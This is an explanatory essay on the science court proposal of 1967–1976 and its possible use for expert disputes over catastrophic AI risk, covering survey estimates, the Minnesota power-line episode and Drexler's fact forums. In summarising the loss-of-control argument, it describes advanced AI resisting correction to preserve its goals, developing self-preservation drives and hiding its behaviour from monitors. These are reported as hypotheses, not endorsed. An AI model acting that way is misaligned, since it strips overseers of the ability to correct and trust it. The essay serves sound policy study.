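# Science courts and adversarial expert hearings for disputed claims about catastrophic AI risk

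## The expert disagreement over AI risk and the idea of a hearing

A science court is a public hearing in which experts who disagree argue a question of fact before judges who belong to neither side. American scientists proposed the idea in 1967 and worked it out in detail in 1976, but nobody has yet tested it at full scale. It is a type of adversarial hearing, in which opposing sides each present a case and test the other's in front of someone neutral, as in a court trial.

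Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts argue about it in papers, interviews and open letters, mostly without having to answer each other's questions, which a hearing would make them do. Whether that would help depends on what exactly they disagree about, and the headline risk estimates are a poor guide to that.

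### How far apart the experts are

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so the gap can't simply be between people who understand the technology and people who don't. Beyond that, the list is weak evidence, because it draws on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and some of the people on it use "catastrophe" to mean extinction while others mean permanent disempowerment.

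AI researchers disagree widely even when a survey asks them all the same question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and about one respondent in twenty went higher, so the often-quoted 5% doesn't really represent the view of the field. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10% and whose middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers', so asking chatbots for the odds will understate how much experts disagree.

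Those researchers answered three years ago, a long time in AI. Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys specialists for forecasts in repeated rounds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a panel of 277 experts, made up of computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median estimates from the ninth round, held in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%. On these estimates, a good part of the risk depends on how fast AI advances.

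In the same panel, experts and superforecasters gave similar odds that AI will do serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave 70%. The dispute is over the most extreme harms, so there is little need for a hearing on whether AI will ever do serious harm.

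*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The median LEAP expert gave 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress.

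Most of that difference probably comes from how "catastrophic" was defined. In the Delphi study it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. A $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than the death of 800 million people. The choice of experts matters too. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, partly through a self-nomination form, and had them rate only the risks they knew about. They concede that this may have drawn in people more worried than experts at large. The 21.5% is also an average of widely varying estimates. After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the panel still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are.

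Other surveys measure which policies respondents support. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Their answers don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone who puts the risk at 2% may want to stop, and someone who puts it at 20% may think the benefits are worth it.

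### Why they differ

The two camps may disagree because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a questionnaire emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 respondents, about two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight ideas, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The familiarity scale had five steps, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

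The answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". People who see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

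Experts' views on AI risk correlated with their familiarity with the safety literature. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that an AI with almost any final goal will find it useful to keep itself running and gather resources. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

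Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them. If so, hearings might help, since they at least put the arguments in front of everybody. But the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, ten people at most, came largely from the same fellowship programme as Field, and they alone could account for much of the correlation. All the responses also predate the AI systems of 2026.

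Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, among them a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI and a magazine article that never mentioned extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to show that the reading caused it. Reading a text for five minutes is very different from days of questioning, so this is only weak evidence against hearings. It does suggest that nobody should expect a hearing to convert the experts themselves.

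Respondents also had more in common than the two outlooks suggest. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore hold both views, which are compatible.

A second explanation has less to do with reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about three things: what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use their abilities against human intentions, and where people will deploy them and with what permissions. These expectations look like better material for a hearing than a bare probability. An opposing advocate can't do much with a witness's estimate of "20%", but can test a witness's claim that no AI system will learn to hide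 its behaviour from its monitors.

### What the sides believe

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in the argument made by people who think loss of control is likely. It is very hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do, so its goals will probably differ somewhat from ours. Whatever its goals are, it will be better able to achieve them if it stays switched on and its goals don't change, so it will resist correction. AI systems that improve themselves may come to surpass human intelligence quickly. Once such a system has the wrong goals and can outplan everyone who might stop it, people are unlikely to regain control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the problem, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, an estimate that requires confidence in nearly every step.

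A larger group makes the weaker claim that extinction is possible, and bad enough that even a modest chance of it calls for precaution. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" and a 10–25% estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The warnings have since become more urgent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The same week, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher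 says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a similar warning from inside Anthropic.

Some sceptics think the claims about catastrophic AI risk are wrong, others object to the attention the subject gets, and one person can hold both views. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, thinks people who are investing heavily in AI companies use talk of extinction to divert attention from the harm that misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy do now.

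The complaint about distraction could be right even if the risk is real. It also includes a factual claim, that talk of extinction draws money and political effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version, that such talk drives hype and investment in AI, and find no evidence for it. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

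### One dispute, followed through a hearing

Suppose a government wants to build a dam near a geological fault. The dam's engineers are confident it would survive a strong earthquake. A group of university geologists think it would collapse. The minister in charge can't judge their technical papers and has watched each side dismiss the other on television.

A hearing starts with the organisers and the two sides agreeing on a narrow factual question. For a proposed dam, they might ask whether it would hold if a magnitude 7 earthquake struck on the known fault. "Is the dam safe?" would be too broad, because how much safety is enough, and at what price, is partly a matter of values. The minister still decides whether to build the dam.

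Each side then has an advocate who gathers the evidence, picks the witnesses and presents the case. In the 1976 design, this advocate is called a "case manager". A referee enforces the rules but has no say in the answer.

Each advocate then cross-examines the other side's witnesses to find the weak points. The lead geologist's model puts the fault 400 metres from the foot of the dam. Asked how she knows, she says the estimate comes from two boreholes, one of which caved in before anyone could take a reading. The engineers, questioned next, say their figures for the strength of the concrete come from samples that cured in a warm laboratory, although the valley freezes for four months a year. All of this was in the appendices, but neither side had any reason to bring up the weak points in its own evidence.

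The judges then write a finding, which states what the evidence supports and why. They might find that the laboratory figures overstate the strength of the concrete, and record that both sides now accept that even the weaker concrete would hold if the fault is more than two kilometres away. They might add that nobody knows where the fault runs, but that six more boreholes would show it. The minister still wouldn't know whether the dam would stand, but could pay for the boreholes next.

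Other ways of consulting experts lack parts of a hearing. A consensus report records what experts can agree on and, where they can't agree, sets their positions side by side, as Bengio and colleagues do for loss of control. A forecasting exercise collects probabilities, and often reasons, but no opponent cross-examines the forecasters and no judge rules on their reasons. A public debate has two sides and an audience, but the speakers can dodge questions and nobody has to write a reasoned finding. The audience may not be neutral either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard began, attendees' median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was 40–60%.

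The 1976 design calls for judges from adjacent scientific fields, who can follow a technical argument without having a stake in it. Such people may be hard to find for AI risk. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the safety literature, and the safety researchers, who knew it best, firmly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. Jurors from the general public have no professional reputation at stake, but they also lack relevant training, and they usually decide after listening to both sides. Members of a lay panel are also non-experts, but they can question the experts themselves. A citizens' jury is a small lay panel that questions experts over several days and then issues findings or recommendations.

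Whoever the judges are, what they can settle depends on the kind of disagreement they are given. Saeri and colleagues distinguish between who is exposed to a given AI risk, which is largely a factual matter that better evidence could in principle resolve, and who ought to take responsibility for it, which is largely a matter of values that more data won't settle. The odds of catastrophe fall between the two, because they sound like a fact but there are no past cases to check an estimate against. The dam's judges could ask for more boreholes, but nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what divides them. But *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the two camps' estimates stood at 20% and 0.12%. So which of the disagreements over catastrophic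 AI risk, if any, could a hearing help with?

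## The science court proposal of 1967 to 1976

The dam hearing follows a design that began with Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer who thought governments got scientific advice in the wrong way. He made this case to a congressional subcommittee in March 1967 and published his proposal in the journal *Science* the same year.

He was worried about what he called "mixed decisions", which have a scientific part and a political or moral part and can't wait until scientists agree (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Supersonic airliners were an example at the time. Scientists could study how much ozone the exhaust would destroy, but how much ozone loss to accept for faster flights was a political or moral question. A government might also have to decide about the aircraft before the chemists agreed.

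Governments usually handled such decisions by appointing a committee of scientists. Kantrowitz objected that the members often arrived with their minds made up, and that the public couldn't hold them to account. An adviser who likes supersonic flight can let that preference colour a summary of the ozone data, and an official reading it can't tell the data from the preference. Courts didn't look much better, since a year earlier the legal scholar Harold Korn had reviewed how judges deal with technical evidence and found "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results".

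Kantrowitz based his remedy on three principles. The first was to answer the scientific question separately from the political or moral one. The second was to separate the roles of judge and advocate, because someone arguing for one option is badly placed to weigh them all. The third was to publish the result, so that others could use it and criticise the judges who reached it.

Hardly anyone noticed the 1967 proposal. When Kantrowitz returned to it in 1975, he added cross-examination so that each side's advocate could expose the weak points in the other's case. He also wanted a group of distinguished people to devote themselves to scientific judgment, which made the proposal much more like a permanent court and less like an improved committee. In *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (2000), Thomas Field, a law professor and not the author of the 2025 questionnaire, quotes Kantrowitz's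 central rule. Under this rule, any scientist who tells the public or officials what the facts are should be ready to answer questions in public, including from expert opponents, a standard that much of the argument over AI risk does not meet.

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, recommended adversarial debate for "trans-scientific" questions, which can be put in scientific terms but which science can't at present answer. Kantrowitz applied the same method to the "hard scientific fact" inside a policy dispute. The probability that AI will wipe out humanity looks much more like Weinberg's kind of question than Kantrowitz's, so a procedure built for the ozone question may not work on it.

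The sociologist Allan Mazur independently made nearly the same proposal after comparing the fights over nuclear power and water fluoridation. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls newspaper advertisements in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power one day and hundreds supported it on another. The public and Mazur came to see technical experts as about as reliable as psychiatric witnesses at a trial. In the version he published in 1973, judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity. They could also conclude that neither side was wrong, because the evidence allowed both views, and say whether more research would help. The physicist Hans Bethe put the two men in touch.

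### The procedure of 1976

In early 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to study the idea. Kantrowitz chaired it, and he and Mazur, another member, wrote most of its interim report, which *Science* printed that August. The task force wanted to run a series of trial hearings on real policy issues and then evaluate them.

A case would begin with an issue that the government had to decide and a disagreement among experts about the relevant facts. The organisers would then need money that came from neither side. For the first case, the Task Force wanted a grant from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much of America's basic research.

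The organisers would next choose case managers. They could pick people already arguing for a position, or invite interested groups to submit proposals and select from those, much as a government department chooses a contractor. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, thought this unworkable. One difficulty is that it assumes a dispute with two sides. In the AI case, somebody who thinks extinction nearly certain and somebody who thinks it a 5% risk would both oppose the sceptics but would want to defend quite different claims. A single case manager for both could easily end up defending the claim that is easiest to attack.

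The court would have at least three judges, all established scientists from fields adjacent to the disputed one. Scientific agencies would choose them jointly, and either side could object to anyone who seemed biased. Critics doubted that competent, unbiased judges existed. Richard Talbott argued that anyone able to follow the technical issues would already have firm views on them. Choosing judges from adjacent fields was meant to avoid this problem, but such judges know less about the subject. How much that matters depends on the question. A physicist can probably follow an argument about the strength of concrete, but might struggle to notice what is missing from one about how AI systems learn.

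The referee would be a scientist advised by a lawyer, because the Task Force wanted scientists to keep full responsibility for the process. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the referee's work, most of which comes before the hearing. The referee collects each side's factual statements and supporting documents, finds out which statements both sides accept, and tries to mediate the differences. The referee's position is weak because the experts are often hostile to each other and the referee can't punish anyone who refuses to cooperate.

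Each case manager lists the facts that matter most to the case, stated without value preferences. The list could include "People who live near a 765-kilovolt line for five years will differ in growth from people who don't," because a study could show it to be false, but not "This power line is an unacceptable danger." Each side then accepts or challenges every statement on the other's list.

The procedure first produces a separate list of the accepted statements, which is available before anyone appears in front of a judge. Mazur considers this list the Task Force's most important addition to the earlier designs. Experts in a public dispute have good reason to focus on their disagreements, so an official who listens to both sides may never learn how much they agree on.

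Only the challenged statements go to a public hearing, where each case manager presents evidence to the judges and answers the other's attacks. The Task Force wanted each to have the right "to cross-examine completely the positions taken by his adversary". Thomas Field finds it unclear what that meant. If it meant trial-style questioning, it could be very slow. He cites the notorious case in which American regulators took more than ten years and over 7,700 pages of transcript to decide whether peanut butter should be 87.5% or 90% peanuts. He also doubts that how witnesses behave under questioning helps anyone choose between conflicting statements of scientific fact. That seems right, though the judges could still learn a lot from what the witnesses say.

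Finally the judges write a report that lists the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and the points on which the evidence is inadequate for a finding. They may suggest research that would settle those points. They don't recommend a policy, and their findings stand only until new evidence turns up. "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", the Task Force's members wrote, but they hoped it would provide a credible technical basis for decisions that couldn't wait.

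After several small university trials, Mazur came to expect "no finding" as the normal outcome, because the available data could never settle the claims still in dispute at the end. He concluded that he would now leave out the judges and have the referee help the two sides write down what they agree and disagree about.

### Leesburg and the change of president

Kantrowitz called his proposal the "Institution for Scientific Judgment". The journalist Daniel Greenberg called it a "science court" in a mocking article in February 1976, and the *New York Times* soon published a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Kantrowitz and Mazur later thought the name had seriously hurt the proposal. It reminded people of Galileo's trial, and some critics accused the proposal's supporters of bringing authoritarianism into science.

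In September 1976 about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the meeting. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the proposal's most famous critic. Mazur watched her and Kantrowitz try to persuade each other over lunch, and Mead ended up supporting a trial run of the court.

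People who were there disagreed about how the meeting had gone. Kantrowitz thought it had broadly endorsed the proposal, with some notable exceptions. A reporter for *BioScience* judged the opposition to be clearly in the minority, while *Nature*'s reporter wrote that "nothing was really decided". Some critics, including the physicist Barry Casper, denied that anyone could separate the facts in such disputes from the values. Support for an experiment exceeded support for the institution, perhaps because people could doubt that a science court would work and still want to see one tried.

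That support was considerable. Both candidates in the 1976 presidential election, Ford and Jimmy Carter, endorsed the general principle. In January 1977 the *New York Times* reported the scientific societies' backing under the headline "28 Leaders Endorse Science Court Test", as listed in Cavicchi's bibliography *The Science Court* (1993). Jurs writes that 28 leading organisations endorsed the proposal, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society, but Mazur remembers endorsements from the societies' leaders, which fits the headline. The safer reading is that 28 leaders favoured a test, which commits a scientific society to much less than adopting the idea would.

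*Business Week* reported the same month that the National Science Foundation was preparing to invite bids for a trial of the science court. Then Carter took office, and the plans faded. Mazur attributes this to the new White House's other priorities rather than to hostility toward the science court. Kantrowitz thought that politicians and scientists in Washington had paid lip service to new procedures but wouldn't help create an institution that might be hard to control. He wrote that elected officials weren't interested in something that would limit "their flexibility to state the scientific facts as they wanted them stated".

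New presidents often drop their predecessors' projects, which could explain the loss of interest in 1977 without Kantrowitz's theory. His theory is more useful for explaining why no later administration revived the plan. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore gave another reason, that science and policy probably can't be separated. But there is some independent evidence that official scientific bodies dislike being watched. Thomas Field describes how a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that committees of the National Academy of Sciences had to obey the law on open meetings, and Congress took four days to pass a bill exempting them.

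### The Minnesota power line

The closest anyone came to a full science court was in western Minnesota, where utilities wanted to run a high-voltage power line across farmland. In early 1977 the state's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested using one for the dispute.

Part of the dispute suited a science court well. Opponents feared that the power line's electromagnetic fields would harm people living nearby, and experts disagreed about whether they could. But the protesters in Minnesota and in a similar dispute in New York had many other complaints, several of which Mazur and colleagues list. Utilities were using eminent domain to force unwilling farmers to sell their land. Opponents also thought that the utilities weren't serving the public interest, that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear plants, and that some elected officials weren't doing their jobs. In Minnesota, protesters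 were angry enough to destroy property and clash with the forces guarding the construction sites.

A preliminary grant paid for a mediator, who tried to get the utilities and their opponents to agree on a science court. They never agreed, and by the spring of 1978 the attempt had ended without a formal session.

Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone, later a US senator, published an account that August under the title "The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota". They concluded from the failure that the idea itself didn't work. In 1976, Casper had already given reasons to expect this. He argued that choosing which factual questions are important is a political act, and that reducing a dispute to its facts removes what made people care about it. He wanted to involve the public earlier in technology decisions, and thought this would make scientific judges unnecessary. Minnesota fits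 his argument well, because a finding that the fields were harmless would not have answered a farmer who objected to losing farmland.

Kantrowitz replied in December in the same journal, the *Hastings Center Report*. He said Minnesota couldn't have refuted the science court because one had only been threatened there, never held. Other supporters blamed the timing, since the fight was far advanced when the governor suggested a science court. Kantrowitz also cited two successes. In a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, he said, the mere prospect of a science court had brought the parties together to discuss the evidence, and professional societies had changed their official recommendation as a result. In the other case, the federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

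These two cases are hard to weigh because Kantrowitz was describing the success of his own idea. The fusion case also had an advantage over Minnesota, because a single agency was evaluating proposals and could choose its own procedure. Still, he was right that Minnesota provided no evidence about how well scientific judges would judge. Banks (1980) reviewed the episode in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*. Jurs quotes his description of the proposal as "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable", but a failed negotiation is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

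It does show that a voluntary procedure is useless if the parties refuse to take part. If the supporters were right about timing, that is bad news for a hearing on AI risk, because AI companies have already committed huge sums to building more capable systems and many of the best-known experts have already taken a public position.

### Who wants a hearing

During the New York dispute, Mazur wrote to scientists on both sides, offering to act as a neutral referee. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and thought the lines might be dangerous, sent him a list of factual claims. Experts on the other side sent written criticisms, which Marino and Becker used to improve the list. But when Mazur wanted the experts to debate the claims, those who thought the lines were safe refused as a group.

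They gave various reasons. One considered the adversarial approach "anti-science". Another thought a hearing might give Marino's arguments scientific credibility they didn't deserve, and a third worried that an untried procedure could "go wrong". A fourth warned that a science court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, which had already considered the matter, and that this could have serious consequences for the country's electricity supply.

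The worry about credibility is serious, because giving both sides' experts equal standing creates false balance if one side's evidence is poor. But an expert with a weak case can raise the same objection, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the objection is justified, at least until someone has questioned the experts on both sides.

Mazur later observed that in every case where someone used a procedure of this kind, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the other side needed prodding. The losing side hoped to gain from a hearing, while the winning side could see that it probably wouldn't improve their position and might weaken it. He quotes similar advice from a patent lawyer, who asks why anyone with a doubtful patent would go before an expert arbitrator who can see exactly how weak it is, when a judge with no technical background might not notice.

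This rests on a handful of cases, most of which Mazur or Kantrowitz organised, so "invariably" is weaker evidence of a pattern than it sounds. But the explanation is simple and isn't specific to power lines, since whoever benefits from the way things are going can get what they want without a hearing.

Applied to AI, this suggests that people who want to slow development would ask for a hearing and that the leading companies would see little reason to attend. That could reverse if a government were about to impose strict limits, because the companies would then be the ones who needed to change minds. A refusal by either side would be fairly good evidence about who expected to win the policy fight, but much weaker evidence about who was right on the facts.

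Thomas Field argues that people defending the status quo usually won't bargain until they face a real chance of losing, so a procedure without any power behind it is likely to struggle. He thinks it may be essential to have a third party who can declare that the facts are inadequate. This is a good reply to Mazur's suggestion of doing without judges, because mediation only works if both sides take part, and a side that is winning has more reason to take part if somebody might otherwise rule against it.

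A hearing could also be worth holding even if it persuaded neither side. Mazur and colleagues thought its real audience was members of the public who hadn't yet taken sides. If a science court found grounds to doubt the safety of fluoridated water, they expected people who had never thought about the issue to join the opposition. If it found no scientific basis for the objections to power lines or nuclear plants, political power would probably shift towards the people who wanted to build them.

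### Drexler's fact forums

The engineer Eric Drexler brought the science court into early thinking about advanced technology. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which made nanotechnology famous, was mainly about molecular manufacturing, the use of tiny machines to build products with atomic precision. It also had a chapter on thinking machines and warned that these, along with machines able to copy themselves, could threaten people and life on Earth.

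In a chapter called "Finding the Facts", Drexler took up Kantrowitz's procedure under the name "fact forum", meaning a structured, arbitrated debate between experts. He kept "science court" for a fact forum run by a government. The new name avoided the association with Galileo's trial and made clear that a university or private group could hold such a debate without waiting for the White House.

Twenty years later, in a letter opening the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) complained that institutions for judging facts had fallen far behind mass media "that treat dispute as a sport". He also wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas, which is no longer true.

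Drexler's own field had meanwhile produced the sort of dispute that a fact forum was supposed to handle. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, maintained that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and in 2003 the two men argued about it in print. Drexler came away believing that Smalley had refuted only the popular press's fantasies about swarms of self-copying "nanobots", not the technical proposal. Drexler was not a neutral judge of that, but if the two were arguing about different machines, exchanging factual statements before the debate would have been a good way to find out.

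Congress eventually asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to investigate. Its committee questioned experts and reviewed Drexler's calculations. In 2006 it reported that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments. This finding is very close to what the 1976 Task Force wanted judges to write when the evidence couldn't settle a question. Like many questions about AI risk, this one was about a technology that didn't yet exist. Drexler praised the result as an informed judgment by a competent committee. His praise is slightly awkward for the case for fact forums, because Kantrowitz had set out to replace expert committees.

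## Turning a policy dispute into questions of fact

Kantrowitz's science court and Drexler's fact forum both begin by taking an argument about what to do and extracting questions that evidence could answer. If this step goes wrong, the quality of the judges hardly matters, and several of the science court's first critics thought it was bound to go wrong.

### Who chooses the facts

Professor Earl Callen wrote to *Science* in September 1976 that facts are harder to separate from the rest of a dispute than the Task Force assumed. Casper complained that picking the important questions is a political act, and Jurs lists Nelkin among the critics who agreed.

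Callen worried that a sentence that looks factual can have somebody's values mixed into it, whereas Casper worried about the agenda. A question can be perfectly factual and still be on the agenda only because somebody with the power to choose thought it mattered. Anyone who holds a hearing on whether AI could escape human control is telling the public that this question deserves one. People like Gebru, who think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, would therefore be at a disadvantage before anyone testified.

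Mazur thought the critics wanted facts separated from values more strictly than a hearing requires. He thought the problem with expert testimony was that people who favour different policies tend to present different "facts". A hearing therefore only has to separate out the values that divide the parties. Values that everyone shares can stay, as can those too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, everyone arguing about a nuclear plant thinks cancer is bad, so judges can estimate how many cancers its radiation would cause without debating that first. Mazur found this sorting so easy in practice that he called the objection a "red herring". He saw it as the gut response of people who deny that science is more objective than other routes to knowledge.

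Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, rejects relativism but still finds facts and policy very hard to separate when the question is whether a chemical causes cancer. Suppose rats that eat the chemical develop more tumours than rats that don't. By convention, scientists call the difference significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This protects against false alarms, which makes sense in research, where a false finding misleads everyone who builds on it. But a health agency has more reason to fear missing a real poison. The same tumour counts can lead to "no effect shown" under a strict standard and "probably harmful" under a looser one.

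The chemical's manufacturer and the workers who handle it will want different standards of evidence, so by Mazur's own test the standard is a value and has to be removed from the factual questions. That may leave little for the experts to settle. Cranor expects opposing experts to keep disagreeing about how dangerous a low dose is to people and to agree at most on the number of tumours in each group of rats, which would be little help to a minister.

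One solution is for the judges to show how their answer depends on the standard. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, points out that scientists often have to fill a gap in their knowledge with an assumption, and that each assumption contains a decision about how to act in ignorance. He wants every such assumption labelled and its effect on the final answer stated. The judges could report that the evidence meets the looser standard but not the strict one, and let the minister choose between them. This would work well for one or two assumptions, but with a dozen the finding might be too complicated for anyone to use.

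Kantrowitz never gave up on separating facts from values. In *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995), he concedes that the decision to separate them is itself a value judgment, but adds that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He also appeals to David Hume and Karl Popper, who held that no statement of fact can by itself imply what anyone ought to do.

Hume and Popper give a reason to think that the two kinds of statement really are different, which helps somewhat against Callen's objection but not against Casper's. The 1976 procedure partly meets Casper's objection, because each side writes its own list of the facts it thinks important. But the organisers still decide which sides there are, and to that extent Casper seems right. His objection is a good reason not to treat a hearing's question as the whole dispute, but a weaker reason to leave that question unanswered.

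### Questions of fact that nobody can answer

A question can be free of disputed values and still be useless to a court because answering it would take an impossibly large experiment. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Weinberg gave the example of low doses of radiation. An X-ray dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If smaller doses have proportionally smaller effects, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting this increase would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

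Weinberg's second example, a catastrophic reactor accident, is closer to the AI dispute. Engineers estimated the odds by combining the known failure rates of the parts, and got figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted these figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the figure directly would require running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

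Weinberg also showed how to split a question like this into two parts. The first is what would happen if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped and nobody had added other protection. Ordinary science can answer this, and experts agree that the result would be a catastrophe. The second is whether all the rods could ever fail together. This question is trans-scientific, and experts disagreed about it, with some calling such a failure incredible and others not.

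He counted two other kinds of question as trans-scientific. Some concern how particular people will behave, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis. Others concern value within science, such as which research deserves priority. The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate for the reasons that applied to both the reactor and Khrushchev. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and much depends on what a few companies and governments decide to do.

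A correspondent replied in the same journal, also under the heading *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. Mazur made a similar distinction in *Disputes Between Experts* (1973). This distinction matters a great deal for AI because some questions that can't be answered now will become answerable. Once somebody builds a much more capable system, it will be fairly easy to find out how it behaves, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

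Weinberg wanted adversarial hearings only for trans-scientific questions, partly because such hearings force experts to say where the science stops. Scientists could settle the rest in the usual way, by experiment and mutual criticism. He complained that in the bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor the nuclear scientists on the other side were quite willing to say the question was unresolvable.

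He applied this distinction to the dispute over supersonic airliners. Scientists had already established that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The question of whether the airliners' exhaust would destroy ozone was partly scientific and partly trans-scientific, so a hearing might help. Engineers can also make a trans-scientific question matter less by improving the technology. While experts argued about whether 170 millirems a year was safe, manufacturers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted amount or less.

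### What happened at Syracuse, Berkeley and Dartmouth

A few people tried to turn real disputes into questions of fact. Mazur, who refereed the power line dispute at Syracuse, expected trouble with wording even if everyone was honest, because an expert under attack tends to state a position in a way that nobody can refute. Mazur and colleagues give the example of a scientist who opposed supersonic airliners and wanted a science court to consider whether they would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction at all would make that claim true, although it looks precise. The claim that apple juice harms the human body in some way is also impossible to refute, because no one can examine every kind of harm.

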